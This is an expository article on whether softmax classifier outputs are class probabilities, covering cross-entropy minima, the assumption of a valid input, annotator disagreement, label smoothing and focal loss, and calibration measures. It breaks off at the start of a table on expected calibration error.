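# Softmax outputs as class probabilities: calibration and the assumption of a valid input

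## What a softmax classifier outputs

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories from a fixed list. Most neural network classifiers end in a softmax function, which turns the network's raw scores, one per category, into positive numbers that sum to one. Textbooks and software usually present these numbers as probabilities. But suppose a network trained on photographs of cats, dogs and horses is given a photograph of a teapot and outputs "dog, 90%". Nobody looking at the picture would put the chance of a dog near 90%, so it is unclear what the number is a probability of.

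*A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) describes a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of a cactus and outputs 0.15 and 0.85. These numbers are illustrative rather than measured, but the softmax formula makes any such classifier output two positive numbers that sum to 1, even when the picture shows neither animal.

### From scores to outputs

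The input, written x, is whatever the network receives. For a photograph it is a list of pixel brightnesses. The label is the true class of an input, and during training people supply it along with each example. From x the network computes one number a_k for each class k. These raw scores are the logits. A logit can be negative, or it can be 40, and the logits of an input do not sum to anything in particular. The softmax output for class k is

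y_k = exp(a_k) / (exp(a_1) + exp(a_2) + … + exp(a_K))

where K is the number of classes and exp(a) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power a.

If the logits are 2 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for horse, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives 0.665 for dog, 0.245 for cat and 0.090 for horse. The largest output, here 0.665, is the network's confidence. Because the exponential function always increases, the outputs are in the same order as the logits. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, points out that anyone who wants only the top class can therefore skip the softmax.

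The name dates from 1989, when Bridle, in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, recommended the formula for networks that must pick one of several classes. The usual practice was to apply a separate logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, to each output. That suits independent yes-or-no questions, but it doesn't make the outputs add up to one, as Bridle's formula does. The formula is called "soft max" because it acts as a smooth version of "winner-take-all".

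Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad its outputs are. The usual loss for a softmax classifier is cross-entropy, which for a single example is minus the natural logarithm of the output for the true class. If the photograph above shows a dog, the loss is −ln 0.665, or 0.41. If it shows a cat, the loss is 1.41, and if it shows a horse, 2.41. The loss grows without limit as the output for the true class approaches zero, so a confident mistake produces a large loss.

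The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the output minus the target, where the target is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. For the dog photograph, the slopes are −0.335 for dog, +0.245 for cat and +0.090 for horse. A training step therefore pushes the dog logit up and the cat and horse logits down in proportion to their outputs. Training on many labelled examples can give the outputs a meaning that the softmax formula alone does not.

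### What the formula fixes and what it throws away

Now add 10 to every logit, so that they become 12, 11 and 10. Each exponential grows by a factor of exp(10), about 22,000, and so does their sum. The factor cancels:

exp(a_k + c) / Σ exp(a_i + c) = exp(c) exp(a_k) / (exp(c) Σ exp(a_i)) = y_k

The outputs are still 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, because they depend only on the differences between logits. In the example, the dog logit is 1 higher than the cat logit, so the dog output is e times the cat output, whatever the other logits are. In general, the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their outputs. "Logit" originally meant the logarithm of odds.

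The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives the same property from the weights. In a simple softmax model, each class has its own list of weights. Subtracting any one class's weights from those of every class leaves the probabilities unchanged.

For the teapot, this means that "dog, 90%" requires only a dog logit about 2.9 above the other two, if those are equal. Logits of 12.9, 10 and 10 produce this output, and so do −7.1, −10 and −10. The softmax discards any information that the overall level of the logits may carry about whether the picture shows an animal. The cross-entropy loss does not depend on that level either. It equals the log-sum-exp, which is the logarithm of the softmax's denominator (ln 11.11 = 2.41 in the example), minus the logit of the true class. Adding a constant to every logit changes both terms by that constant, so their difference stays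 the same.

The outputs also sum to one for every input, since the numerators add up to the denominator. This is true whether the input is a dog, a teapot or random static, and even if the network is untrained. The listed classes share the whole total, so nothing is left for "none of these". *Automatic Hand Sign Recognition* (Nakjai and Katanyukul, 2021) describes this problem in a system for Thai finger spelling, which has 25 hand postures. A hand moving from one posture to the next often forms no sign, but the classifier still assigns it to one of the 25, which is always wrong in such cases.

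Softmax assumes that every input belongs to exactly one of the listed classes, so its outputs can mislead when a photograph fits two. Fakour and colleagues imagine a photograph of a cat and a dog for which their classifier outputs 0.5 and 0.5. The evidence for each animal might be excellent, even though a reader would naturally take these scores for indecision. A system that scored each animal separately might have given 0.9 to both. Where several labels can apply at once, Dive into Deep Learning recommends going back to a separate logistic function for each.

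The outputs also depend on which classes are on the list. Removing "horse" from the example, with the photograph and the other logits unchanged, raises dog from 0.665 to 0.731 and cat from 0.245 to 0.269. The ratio between dog and cat stays the same. People who compare models have to guard against this effect. The *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026), which concerns language models doing small additions, scores every model over the same candidate answers, 2 to 36, even though the correct sums run only from 2 to 18. When a language model generates text, the list is its vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary size at tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

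### Why summing to one is not enough

*Making Sense of Softmax*, a post on an Emory University blog, describes a common inference: because the ten outputs of a ten-class network add up to 1, as a probability distribution does, each must be the chance that the input belongs to that class. Bridle originally reasoned in the opposite direction. He wanted to read the outputs as probabilities, asked what conditions they would have to satisfy, and concluded that they must be positive and sum to 1. Those conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The shares of a household budget also meet them, but they are not the probabilities of random events.

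If we replace e with 2 in the softmax formula, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give 4, 2 and 1, and dividing by their sum, 7, yields 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143. These outputs are still positive, sum to one and rank the animals in the same order. But the dog output is now 0.571 instead of 0.665, and at most one of these values can be the frequency with which photographs like this one show a dog. To determine which, if either, is correct, we need facts about the photographs and about how the network learned from them.

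### Conditional probability in one table

Conditional probability is needed to specify which frequency is meant. P(A|B), read "the probability of A given B", is the share of cases with B in which A also holds. Suppose people upload 1,000 photographs to the animal classifier, and 200 of them show something other than a cat, dog or horse. Suppose also that 100 of the 1,000 are so blurred that they reach the network as the same input x, a brown rounded shape with something curved sticking out at one side.

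| | Cat | Dog | Horse | None of these | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input x (the blurred shape) | 1 | 18 | 1 | 80 | 100 |
| Any other input | 299 | 282 | 199 | 120 | 900 |
| Total | 300 | 300 | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |

Of the 100 photographs that look like x, 18 show dogs, so P(dog|x) is 0.18. Bayes' rule reaches the same number by another route:

P(dog|x) = P(x|dog) × P(dog) / P(x)

Of the 300 dog photographs, 18 look like x, a fraction of 0.06. Dogs make up 0.3 of all the photographs, and x makes up 0.1 of them. Bayes' rule gives the probability that x shows a dog as 0.06 × 0.3 / 0.1 = 0.18. The rule is useful when we know how often dogs produce a certain picture and want to know how often that picture shows a dog. The denominator, P(x), covers everything that can produce the picture, including teapots.

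Let s mean that the input is valid, so its true class is one the network was trained on. Of the 100 photographs that look like x, only 20 are valid, and 18 of those show dogs. So P(dog|x,s), the probability of a dog given this input and given that it is valid, is 0.90. The probability that the input is valid, P(s|x), is 0.20, and multiplying the two gives P(dog|x), which is 0.18. The share of valid photographs is higher in the whole collection than among those that look like x. Nakjai, Ponsawat and Katanyukul (2021), in *Latent Cognizance*, calculate this overall share by adding the overall probabilities of the trained classes, which here gives 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8.

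### Three readings of the same number

The most sceptical reading is that a softmax output is a normalised score, not the probability of anything, and that only its ranking of the classes is meaningful. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, reprint a long list of similar complaints, including Tucker Kirven's remark that "Just adding a softmax activation does not magically turn outputs into probabilities." Kirven's remark is plainly right about the formula.

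Most of the complaints on the list, however, are that a high output does not show that the input resembles anything in the network's training data. An output could fail to show this and still be a sound probability of something narrower. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), who compiled much of the list in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, defend softmax confidence in part, and attribute most of their conflict with one critical paper to overly strong wording and differences in the task. A single confident mistake does not prove the sceptics right either, because a well-calibrated classifier would still be wrong in about two of every thousand predictions made with a confidence of 0.998. Akhavan Attar and colleagues show an image that a network misclassified with that confidence, ranking the true class only 27th.

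The usual interpretation is that the output for class k is P(k|x), the probability of the class given the input. Dive into Deep Learning uses this interpretation to derive the cross-entropy loss, and Bridle said that a classifier network should output these probabilities. For the table, the values of P(k|x) for cat, dog and horse are 0.01, 0.18 and 0.01, which sum to 0.20. The three softmax outputs must sum to one, so no amount of training can make them match these values on that input.

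The remaining reading of the output is P(k|x,s), the probability of class k given that the input x is valid. Nakjai and Katanyukul present it as a more precise statement of what the output means than the usual reading. In *Recognition Awareness*, Katanyukul and Nakjai (2021) define s as "the class is 1, or 2, or 3, and so on up to K", and note that other authors had stated the same condition. Bridle also attached it to the formula for recognising spoken words, stating that the sound "could only have come from one of a set of known" models, one for each word.

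From the table, P(k|x,s) is 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, which a softmax can produce. Read this way, the teapot's 90% is the probability that the picture shows a dog, given that it shows a cat, a dog or a horse. The overall probability that it shows a dog could still be 18%, or practically zero. If every input is certain to be valid, P(k|x) and P(k|x,s) are equal, which may be why the condition is so easy to leave unstated.

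Even when interpreted correctly, a softmax output can be inaccurate. A network could output 0.90 for an input where the true P(dog|x,s) is 0.60, and the formula would not reveal the error. Dive into Deep Learning therefore treats whether outputs match observed frequencies as an empirical question, to be answered using examples held back from training.

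## Why training can make the outputs class probabilities

Any accuracy that softmax outputs have as class probabilities must come from training, and the mathematics of cross-entropy loss gives a reason to expect some. If the same input appears many times with varying labels, the average loss is lowest when each output equals the share of labels that its class received. This result is exact, but it applies only at the minimum of the average loss, which a real network trained on a finite set of photographs may not reach.

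### The minimum of the loss

Take the blurred brown shape again, and suppose that twenty training photographs reach the network as that same input x. People have labelled 18 of them dog, one cat and one horse. Write p_k for the share of label k, so that p is 0.90 for dog and 0.05 for each of the others. The network cannot tell the twenty photographs apart, so it gives all of them the same outputs y_k. Its average loss over them is

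L = −Σ p_k ln y_k

Adding and subtracting Σ p_k ln p_k splits this into two parts:

L = −Σ p_k ln p_k + Σ p_k ln(p_k / y_k)

The sum before the plus sign is the entropy of the labels, a measure of how unpredictable they are. It depends only on the photographs, and no change to the network can reduce it. The sum after the plus sign is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the outputs are from the label shares. It can't be negative, because ln t is at most t − 1 for any positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = y_k/p_k gives

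−Σ p_k ln(p_k / y_k) = Σ p_k ln(y_k / p_k) ≤ Σ p_k (y_k/p_k − 1) = Σ y_k − Σ p_k = 0

The last step holds because the outputs and the shares both sum to one. The divergence is zero only if y_k = p_k for every class, so the loss has a single minimum, at the label shares.

For the blurred shape, the entropy is 0.394, and outputs of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 give exactly that loss. With the remainder split evenly, the loss rises to 0.539 if the dog output is 0.99 and to 0.621 if it is 0.60. The slopes give the same result. At a dog output of 0.99, each of the 18 dog photographs contributes a slope of −0.01 to the dog logit and each of the other two contributes +0.99. The average is +0.09, so a training step lowers the logit, whereas at 0.90 the contributions cancel.

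Squared error has the same minimum. Here the loss for one photograph is the sum of (y_k − t_k)², where t_k is the target for class k, 1 or 0 as before. Averaged over the labels, the term for class k is

(y_k − p_k)² + p_k(1 − p_k)

The network can only affect the squared difference, which vanishes at y_k = p_k.

Many reasonable-looking losses lack this property. One example is one minus the output for the true class. The average loss for the blurred shape would be 0.185 if the outputs matched the label shares, but only 0.10 if the network gave dog an output of 1, so training would push the network toward false certainty.

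Statisticians studied the difference long before neural networks were common, as a problem of paying forecasters. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace it to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a penalty that a dishonest forecaster could not game. A scoring rule is strictly proper if the expected penalty is lowest only when the forecaster states the true distribution. Cross-entropy and squared error, also called the logarithmic score and the Brier score, are both strictly proper. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, illustrate the logarithmic score with a bet on rain, in which a forecaster who states a probability q of rain receives ln q if it rains and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. If the true chance is a, the expected reward peaks where a/q = (1 − a)/(1 − q), which holds only when q = a.

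### Bridle's case for softmax, and a test with known answers

When Bridle proposed the softmax in 1989, networks usually learned by minimizing squared error, and he called it well known that the outputs that minimize it are the class probabilities. So training already targeted probabilities without the softmax. The softmax guaranteed that the outputs formed a distribution at every stage, even when training fell short of that target, and it let him replace squared error with a score based on relative entropy (the Kullback-Leibler divergence). When each example has one label, that score is the cross-entropy used today.

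He also gave a more intuitive argument for it. If the network drew a class at random for each training example, using its outputs as the probabilities, the chance of drawing every label correctly would be the product of the outputs for the true classes. Minimising the total cross-entropy is the same as maximising that chance.

*Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities* (Richard and Lippmann, 1991) proves that outputs equal to the class probabilities minimize squared error, and also minimize a version of cross-entropy that scores each output as a separate yes-or-no forecast. An output of 0.6 might therefore simply mean that the classes overlap. Richard and Lippmann thought that most researchers missed this, treating outputs as yes-or-no values that should be near 0 or 1 and taking anything in between as a sign that the network needed more training. The now-standard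 combination, softmax with minus the logarithm of the true class's output, appears in the paper as the "normalized-likelihood" cost function.

A proof about the minimum doesn't show how close training gets to it, so they also built problems with known probabilities, in which each input was a single number. In one problem, each of three classes had its own bell curve, with equal widths and different centres. In the other, each of two classes drew from a pair of bell curves, and the four curves alternated between the classes along the line. The true probability of one class therefore falls, rises and falls again as the input increases. They trained three kinds of network on 4,000 examples per class: an ordinary layered network with 24 hidden units, a polynomial network, and a radial basis function network, whose units respond to inputs near particular centres.

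All three networks followed the true curves well where examples were plentiful, and worst where the input was rare for every class. In those regions the polynomial network behaved erratically, and the radial basis outputs fell towards zero regardless of the true probability. Accuracy fell with fewer examples (3,000 and then 1,000 per class) and with fewer hidden units in the layered network (12 and then 4). Accuracy was also fairly sensitive to the size of the training steps, but the choice among the three losses made little difference. These results are plotted curves for one-dimensional inputs, so they show that a network can get near the minimum but are little evidence of how near a photograph classifier gets.

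The outputs of the layered network always summed to nearly one, although its design didn't require it, and Richard and Lippmann suggested, against Bridle, that normalising them might be unnecessary. That seems fair for well-covered inputs. For other inputs, the sums for the other two networks drifted away from one, and Richard and Lippmann proposed using such drift as a warning of inaccurate estimates. This check can't be used on a softmax network, because its outputs always sum to one.

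### What has to hold in practice

The derivation relied on twenty photographs that look identical to the network, but real photographs almost never repeat. With one photograph per input, the observed share is 1 for its label and 0 for the rest, and the training loss is lowest when the outputs are also 1 and 0. Mucsányi and colleagues point out more generally that training on a finite set guarantees only the frequencies observed in that set. If a network outputs 0.90 for the blurred shape, it is because the network treats similar photographs alike, and the derivation doesn't determine which photographs it will treat this way.

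*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) shows how this goes wrong in logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, which has two classes and a single layer of weights. The paper studies problems in which the labels are partly random, the true class probabilities follow the logistic formula exactly, and there are more weights than training examples (2,000 against 1,000 in its illustration). With that many weights, some setting classifies every training example correctly, even though the labels are partly random. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, then enlarges the weights without limit and drives the outputs towards 0 and 1.

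They prove that the error in the resulting probabilities stays above a positive constant, and that the expected loss on new data grows without bound. If training stops at the right moment, the outputs approach the true probabilities as the number of examples grows. In the proof, that moment depends on the true weights, which nobody knows in practice, so the theorem shows that a good stopping point exists but not how to find it.

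The derivation requires a low expected loss over fresh draws from the training distribution, which a low training loss does not ensure. Penalising large weights is another way to keep the two losses close, and *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) proves a calibration guarantee for this method.

Even if a loss has the right minimum, training may not find it. Mucsányi and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, using two losses that favour truthful confidence. With cross-entropy, the network reached about 67% accuracy. With the other loss, which scores only whether the network's top guess is right, it reached 54% even after tuning.

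A network that is too simple can't learn the true probabilities, however much data it is trained on. In Richard and Lippmann's alternating problem, the true probability falls, rises and falls again, while a single logistic curve can only rise or only fall, so even its best fit would be wrong over much of the input range.

The remaining premise is that classes are as common in use as they were in training. When they are not, Richard and Lippmann's correction divides each output by the class's frequency in training, multiplies it by the class's frequency in use, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of cats, dogs and horses outputs 0.245 for cat, 0.665 for dog and 0.090 for horse on a photograph. At a stable where 80% of the photographs show horses and 10% show each of the others, the corrected values are 0.15, 0.41 and 0.44, so the top class changes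 from dog to horse.

The correction needs only counts of each class, not new photographs. For a network that diagnoses diseases, these could come from health statistics. The correction assumes that horses at the stable look like those in the training set. It also explains why Richard and Lippmann warned against the then-common practice of filling a training set with frequently confused examples, which can distort the probabilities without necessarily reducing errors.

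### Inputs that the training distribution never produces

All of this concerns an average over the training distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel state that, under a strictly proper rule, the expected loss is lowest exactly when the predictions match the true conditional probabilities for "almost" every input. Here "almost" means that the predictions may be wrong on any set of inputs that has zero probability under the training distribution.

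Suppose the animal classifier's training distribution contains no teapots. If we changed its output for every possible teapot photograph from "dog, 90%" to "horse, 99%", the expected loss would stay the same. A perfectly trained network could therefore output anything for a teapot. The same is true for an X-ray of a dog if the distribution contains none, even though dog is a trained class. We can't predict from the derivation what real networks output for such inputs, so we have to test them. Every training label names a listed class, so the shares p_k that the outputs approach are shares among valid inputs.

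### Whose probability, when people disagree

A blurred photograph of an animal has a right answer, because a particular animal was in front of the camera. But the loss compares the outputs only with the labels, which are people's judgements, so the probabilities that the outputs approach depend on how those judgements were collected.

Suppose 60% of annotators would call a certain picture a dog and 40% would call it a cat. If each training label comes from one annotator chosen at random, the share of dog labels for such pictures is 0.60. If each label is the majority vote of five annotators, the share is 0.68, and with fifty-one annotators it is about 0.93. Networks trained perfectly on these three kinds of label would give different outputs for the same picture, and each output would be the correct probability for its own kind of label.

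In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) measured such disagreement directly by collecting 511,400 judgements of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, about 51 per image. They released these as CIFAR-10H. They then trained eight network designs twice, once on the share of people who chose each label and once on a single label per image. On other CIFAR-10 images, training on the shares raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% and lowered cross-entropy from 0.7 to 0.5. They scored this test against the dataset's official labels, so here the spread of human opinion also helped the networks estimate what the pictures showed.

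Some tasks may have no correct answer apart from the annotators' opinions. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that where annotators genuinely disagree, the "annotation distribution is the ground truth". This is persuasive for judgements such as whether a message is polite, but much less so for the blurred photograph, which may show a cat even if annotators split 60 to 40 on the label.

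In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They imagined an oracle that outputs the exact human shares for every pair of sentences. Scored against majority labels, the oracle is always right, but its confidence is often well below 1. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary trained language model. ChaosNLI was built from contested examples, so the oracle's error would be smaller on most datasets, but matching the human shares would still conflict with calibration against majority labels wherever people disagree.

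Baan and colleagues propose comparing the outputs for each example with the share of people who chose each class. Dividing RoBERTa's logits by a constant, a common way to improve calibration, cut the calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03 but reduced the average distance from the human shares only from 0.26 to 0.22.

Adjusting a network's logits to improve calibration against one set of labels can even worsen it against another. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, constructed a three-class problem in which annotators split 70 to 30 over one cluster of inputs, and trained a network on majority votes. Adjusting the logits to fit those votes reduced the calibration error against the votes from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error against labels from randomly chosen annotators from 6.26% to 9.64%. Both results are valid because the first compares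 the outputs with the probability that a class wins the majority vote, and the second with the probability that a randomly chosen annotator picks it.

Matching the annotators does not require many labels for every example. If we draw one annotator's label at random, the expected cross-entropy is the same as with the full shares. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) tested this on CIFAR-10H in *Same Target, Different Basins*. They measured cross-entropy against the human shares, where lower is better. Training on the full shares gave 0.510, training on a label drawn afresh in each pass through the data gave 0.505, and training on majority votes gave 0.728. Keeping each drawn label for fifty passes before drawing again worsened the result to 0.669. The expected loss was still the same, but the network had time to fit those particular labels.

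Small panels also limit how precisely anyone can check the match. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a paper on cyberbullying severity, points out that five labels are only a sample of opinion. Even a model that predicted the exact split among all annotators could not match the paper's five sampled labels exactly.

### Losses that move the target

Some popular training methods deliberately shift the minimum away from the label shares. Label smoothing replaces the usual targets of 1 and 0. As *probly* (2026) writes it, the new target for class k is (1 − ε) if k is the label and 0 otherwise, plus ε/K for every class, with ε often set to 0.1. Averaging over the labels at x shows where the outputs now head:

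y_k = (1 − ε) p_k + ε/K

With three classes and label smoothing of ε = 0.1, the dog output for the blurred shape approaches 0.843 instead of 0.90. The output approaches only 0.933 even for a photograph that everyone labels dog. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) describes this as "smoothing the true conditional being learned".

Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy for each example by (1 − y)^γ, where y is the output for the true class and γ is a setting, often 2. With γ = 2, an example whose true class already gets 0.9 counts for 1% of its usual loss, so harder examples have more influence on training. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* that the outputs at the minimum still rank the classes correctly, but that focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above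 zero. Apart from special cases such as complete certainty, a top output above 0.5 at the minimum is always lower than the true class probability. With several classes, a small enough top output can be too high.

*Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) gives the example of an input that occurs 100 times in training, 80 times with a positive label. The table shows the positive-class output that minimises each loss. The focal loss value comes from the paper, and the others follow from the formulas above.

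| Loss | Output at the minimum |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.80 |
| Squared error | 0.80 |
| Cross-entropy with label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.77 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | about 0.62 |
| One minus the output for the true class | 1.00 |

Label smoothing and focal loss still often make outputs more accurate on new data. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) found that smoothing brought confidence closer to accuracy, and Komisarenko and Kull cite similar results for focal loss. They attribute the improvement to two errors that offset each other. Networks trained with cross-entropy tend to be overconfident on new examples because they fit the training examples too closely. A loss whose minimum is underconfident on the training data reduces that overconfidence.

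How well the errors cancel depends on the data and the settings. Label smoothing also applies the same correction to every image, whether people find it easy or hard to classify. In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's comparison, label smoothing improved the fit of majority-vote training to the human shares from 0.728 to 0.626 (lower is better), but training on the shares themselves reached 0.510.

Both shifts can be reversed in principle. For label smoothing, subtracting ε/K from each output and dividing by 1 − ε recovers the label shares, and Charoenphakdee and colleagues derive a formula that does the same for focal loss. Both formulas are valid only if the network has reached the minimum. If it is overconfident for other reasons, the shift may have cancelled that overconfidence, and reversing it can make accurate outputs overconfident again.

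## What calibration requires and what it leaves open

A single output of 0.90 for "dog" can't be checked against the true class probability, because the photograph's label is either "dog" or not. A group of predictions can be checked by how often they are right. If a network has a confidence of 0.90 on each of 1,000 photographs and classifies about 900 of them correctly, its confidence matches its accuracy on that group. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every confidence value it outputs.

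Weather forecasters were checking calibration a century ago. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song et al., 2021) reprints a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by stated probability. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of the time, so these forecasts were a little low. A rain forecast has only one probability to check, but a softmax has one for each class, and there are several ways to check them.

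### Top prediction, each class, whole output

| Kind of calibration | What must hold for every value v |
|---|---|
| Top prediction | Among inputs with confidence v, a share v have the top class as their true class |
| Each class | Among inputs where the output for class k is v, a share v belong to class k, for every k |
| Whole output | Among inputs with the outputs (v_1, …, v_K), a share v_k belong to class k, for every k |

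*Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a classifier that is calibrated only for its top prediction. With the paper's classes renamed as animals, the classifier outputs 0.6 for cat, 0.1 for dog and 0.3 for horse on half of the photographs, where the true shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. On the other half it outputs 0.4, 0.6 and 0.0, and the true shares are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Its top prediction always has a confidence of 0.6 and is right on 70% of the first half and 50% of the second, which averages to 60%. But when it outputs 0.0 for horse, 20% of the photographs show horses.

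Checking each class separately would expose that classifier, but not another of their examples, which produces these six outputs equally often:

| Cat: output (true share) | Dog: output (true share) | Horse: output (true share) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (0.2) | 0.3 (0.2) | 0.6 (0.6) |
| 0.1 (0.0) | 0.6 (0.7) | 0.3 (0.3) |
| 0.3 (0.2) | 0.1 (0.2) | 0.6 (0.6) |
| 0.3 (0.4) | 0.6 (0.5) | 0.1 (0.1) |
| 0.6 (0.7) | 0.1 (0.0) | 0.3 (0.3) |
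| 0.6 (0.5) | 0.3 (0.4) | 0.1 (0.1) |

The cat output is 0.1 in the first two rows, where the true shares of cats are 0.2 and 0.0, which average 0.1. For every class and every output value, the average true share likewise equals the output. The top prediction is also right 60% of the time, matching its confidence of 0.6, but none of the six outputs matches its true shares.

Calibration of the whole output implies calibration of each class and of the top prediction. Calibration of each class usually comes with calibration of the top prediction, but Silva Filho and colleagues give an exception with 40 examples. Their classifier is calibrated for each class but is right on only 35% of the 20 examples where its confidence is 0.4.

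Many studies check calibration only for the top prediction, which is enough if nobody uses the other outputs. Vaicenavicius and colleagues describe a car whose classifier gives a 90% probability that the road ahead is empty. The remaining 10% might be on "person" or on "animal", and the car should perhaps drive differently in the two cases, but checking only the top prediction doesn't distinguish them. *Beyond temperature scaling* (2019) shows a CIFAR-10 network that is nearly calibrated for its top prediction but far from calibrated when each class is checked.

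### Why calibration is weaker than the class probability

Every row of the first table groups inputs by the network's output, whereas a class probability depends on the input itself. If the outputs equal P(k|x,s) for every valid input, they are calibrated on valid inputs in all three senses, but outputs can be calibrated in all three senses on valid inputs without equaling P(k|x,s) for each one.

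Of the 800 valid photographs in the table of uploads, 300 show cats, 300 show dogs and 200 show horses. A program that ignores the picture and always outputs 0.375 for cat, 0.375 for dog and 0.25 for horse is perfectly calibrated on them. It gives the same output for a sharp photograph of a horse as for the blurred brown shape, whose true probability of being a dog is 0.90. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, call such a system "perfectly-calibrated but useless".

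Many calibrated classifiers lie between this program and the true class probabilities. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that grouping inputs by any feature, such as the background colour of the photograph or the time of day, and outputting the class frequencies in each group gives a calibrated classifier. Two calibrated classifiers can therefore disagree about the same input. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, note that one calibrated forecaster may give a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and another 30%. Each percentage can match how often it rains on the days that forecaster groups with tomorrow.

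Calibration is still useful for making decisions. In Gopalan and Hu's example, the loss is 0.1 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 for getting caught in the rain without one. Someone who knew the true probability of rain should carry the umbrella whenever that probability is at least 0.1. If the forecast is calibrated, the same threshold is the best rule for someone who sees only the forecast, but the result may be poor. If it rains on 30% of days and the forecast is always 30%, this person carries the umbrella every day and has an average loss of 0.07, compared with zero under a perfect forecast.

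### Calibration and refinement

Proper scores, such as squared error and cross-entropy, penalise both miscalibration and vagueness, and it is possible to separate the two penalties. Let c_k be the share of class k among all inputs that receive the same outputs as x, and let t_k be the target, 1 or 0. For squared error, averaging over inputs gives

average of Σ(y_k − t_k)² = average of Σ(y_k − c_k)² + average of Σ(c_k − t_k)²

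The cross term is zero because the targets in each group average to c_k. The part with y_k − c_k is the calibration loss, and the part with c_k − t_k is the refinement loss, which is large when inputs from different classes receive the same output. Proper scores in general have a similar split.

Silva Filho and colleagues work through an example with ten inputs of three kinds. The classes are again renamed as animals.

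| Inputs | True classes | Output for cat, dog, horse | Shares among inputs with that output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of kind A | 3 cats, 1 dog | 0.9, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.75, 0.25, 0.00 |
| Two of kind B | 1 cat, 1 dog | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.17, 0.50, 0.33 |
| Four of kind C | 2 dogs, 2 horses | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.17, 0.50, 0.33 |

The squared error is 0.712, of which 0.195 is calibration loss and 0.517 is refinement loss. Replacing each output with the shares in the last column would remove the calibration loss without changing the network, but the refinement loss would remain. Of the refinement loss, 0.067 arises because kinds B and C receive the same output although their true classes differ. The other 0.45 would remain even if the classifier output the exact class shares for each kind.

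Always outputting the overall class frequencies, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, gives a squared error of 0.64 on these inputs, all of it refinement loss. This is lower than the network's error of 0.712, even though the network separates kind A from the rest. Correcting the network's outputs reduces its error to 0.517, which is lower than 0.64.

Ferrer and Ramos conclude that people should compare classifiers by proper scores and use calibration measures only to diagnose a fault that they intend to fix. This is good advice for choosing a classifier, since a slightly miscalibrated network can be far more useful than a calibrated program that ignores its input. But someone who wants to know whether predictions made at 0.90 are right nine times in ten needs to see the calibration part of the score separately, because a vague but calibrated classifier can have the same total score as a sharp but overconfident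 one.

Some authors use "refinement" for a related property, how well confidence separates a classifier's correct predictions from its mistakes. Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, found that common calibration methods often reduce refinement. They imagine a tumour classifier that is right on 70% of its malignant predictions and 80% of its benign ones. Giving every malignant prediction a confidence of 0.7 and every benign one 0.8 would calibrate the classifier, but doctors could no longer tell its clear cases from its doubtful ones.

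### Expected calibration error

Measuring calibration is harder than defining it, because a network rarely outputs exactly the same confidence twice. The usual solution is to sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total, and the other two terms are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Here is an invented example with 100 predictions from the animal classifier, whose confidence can't fall below one third:

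| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
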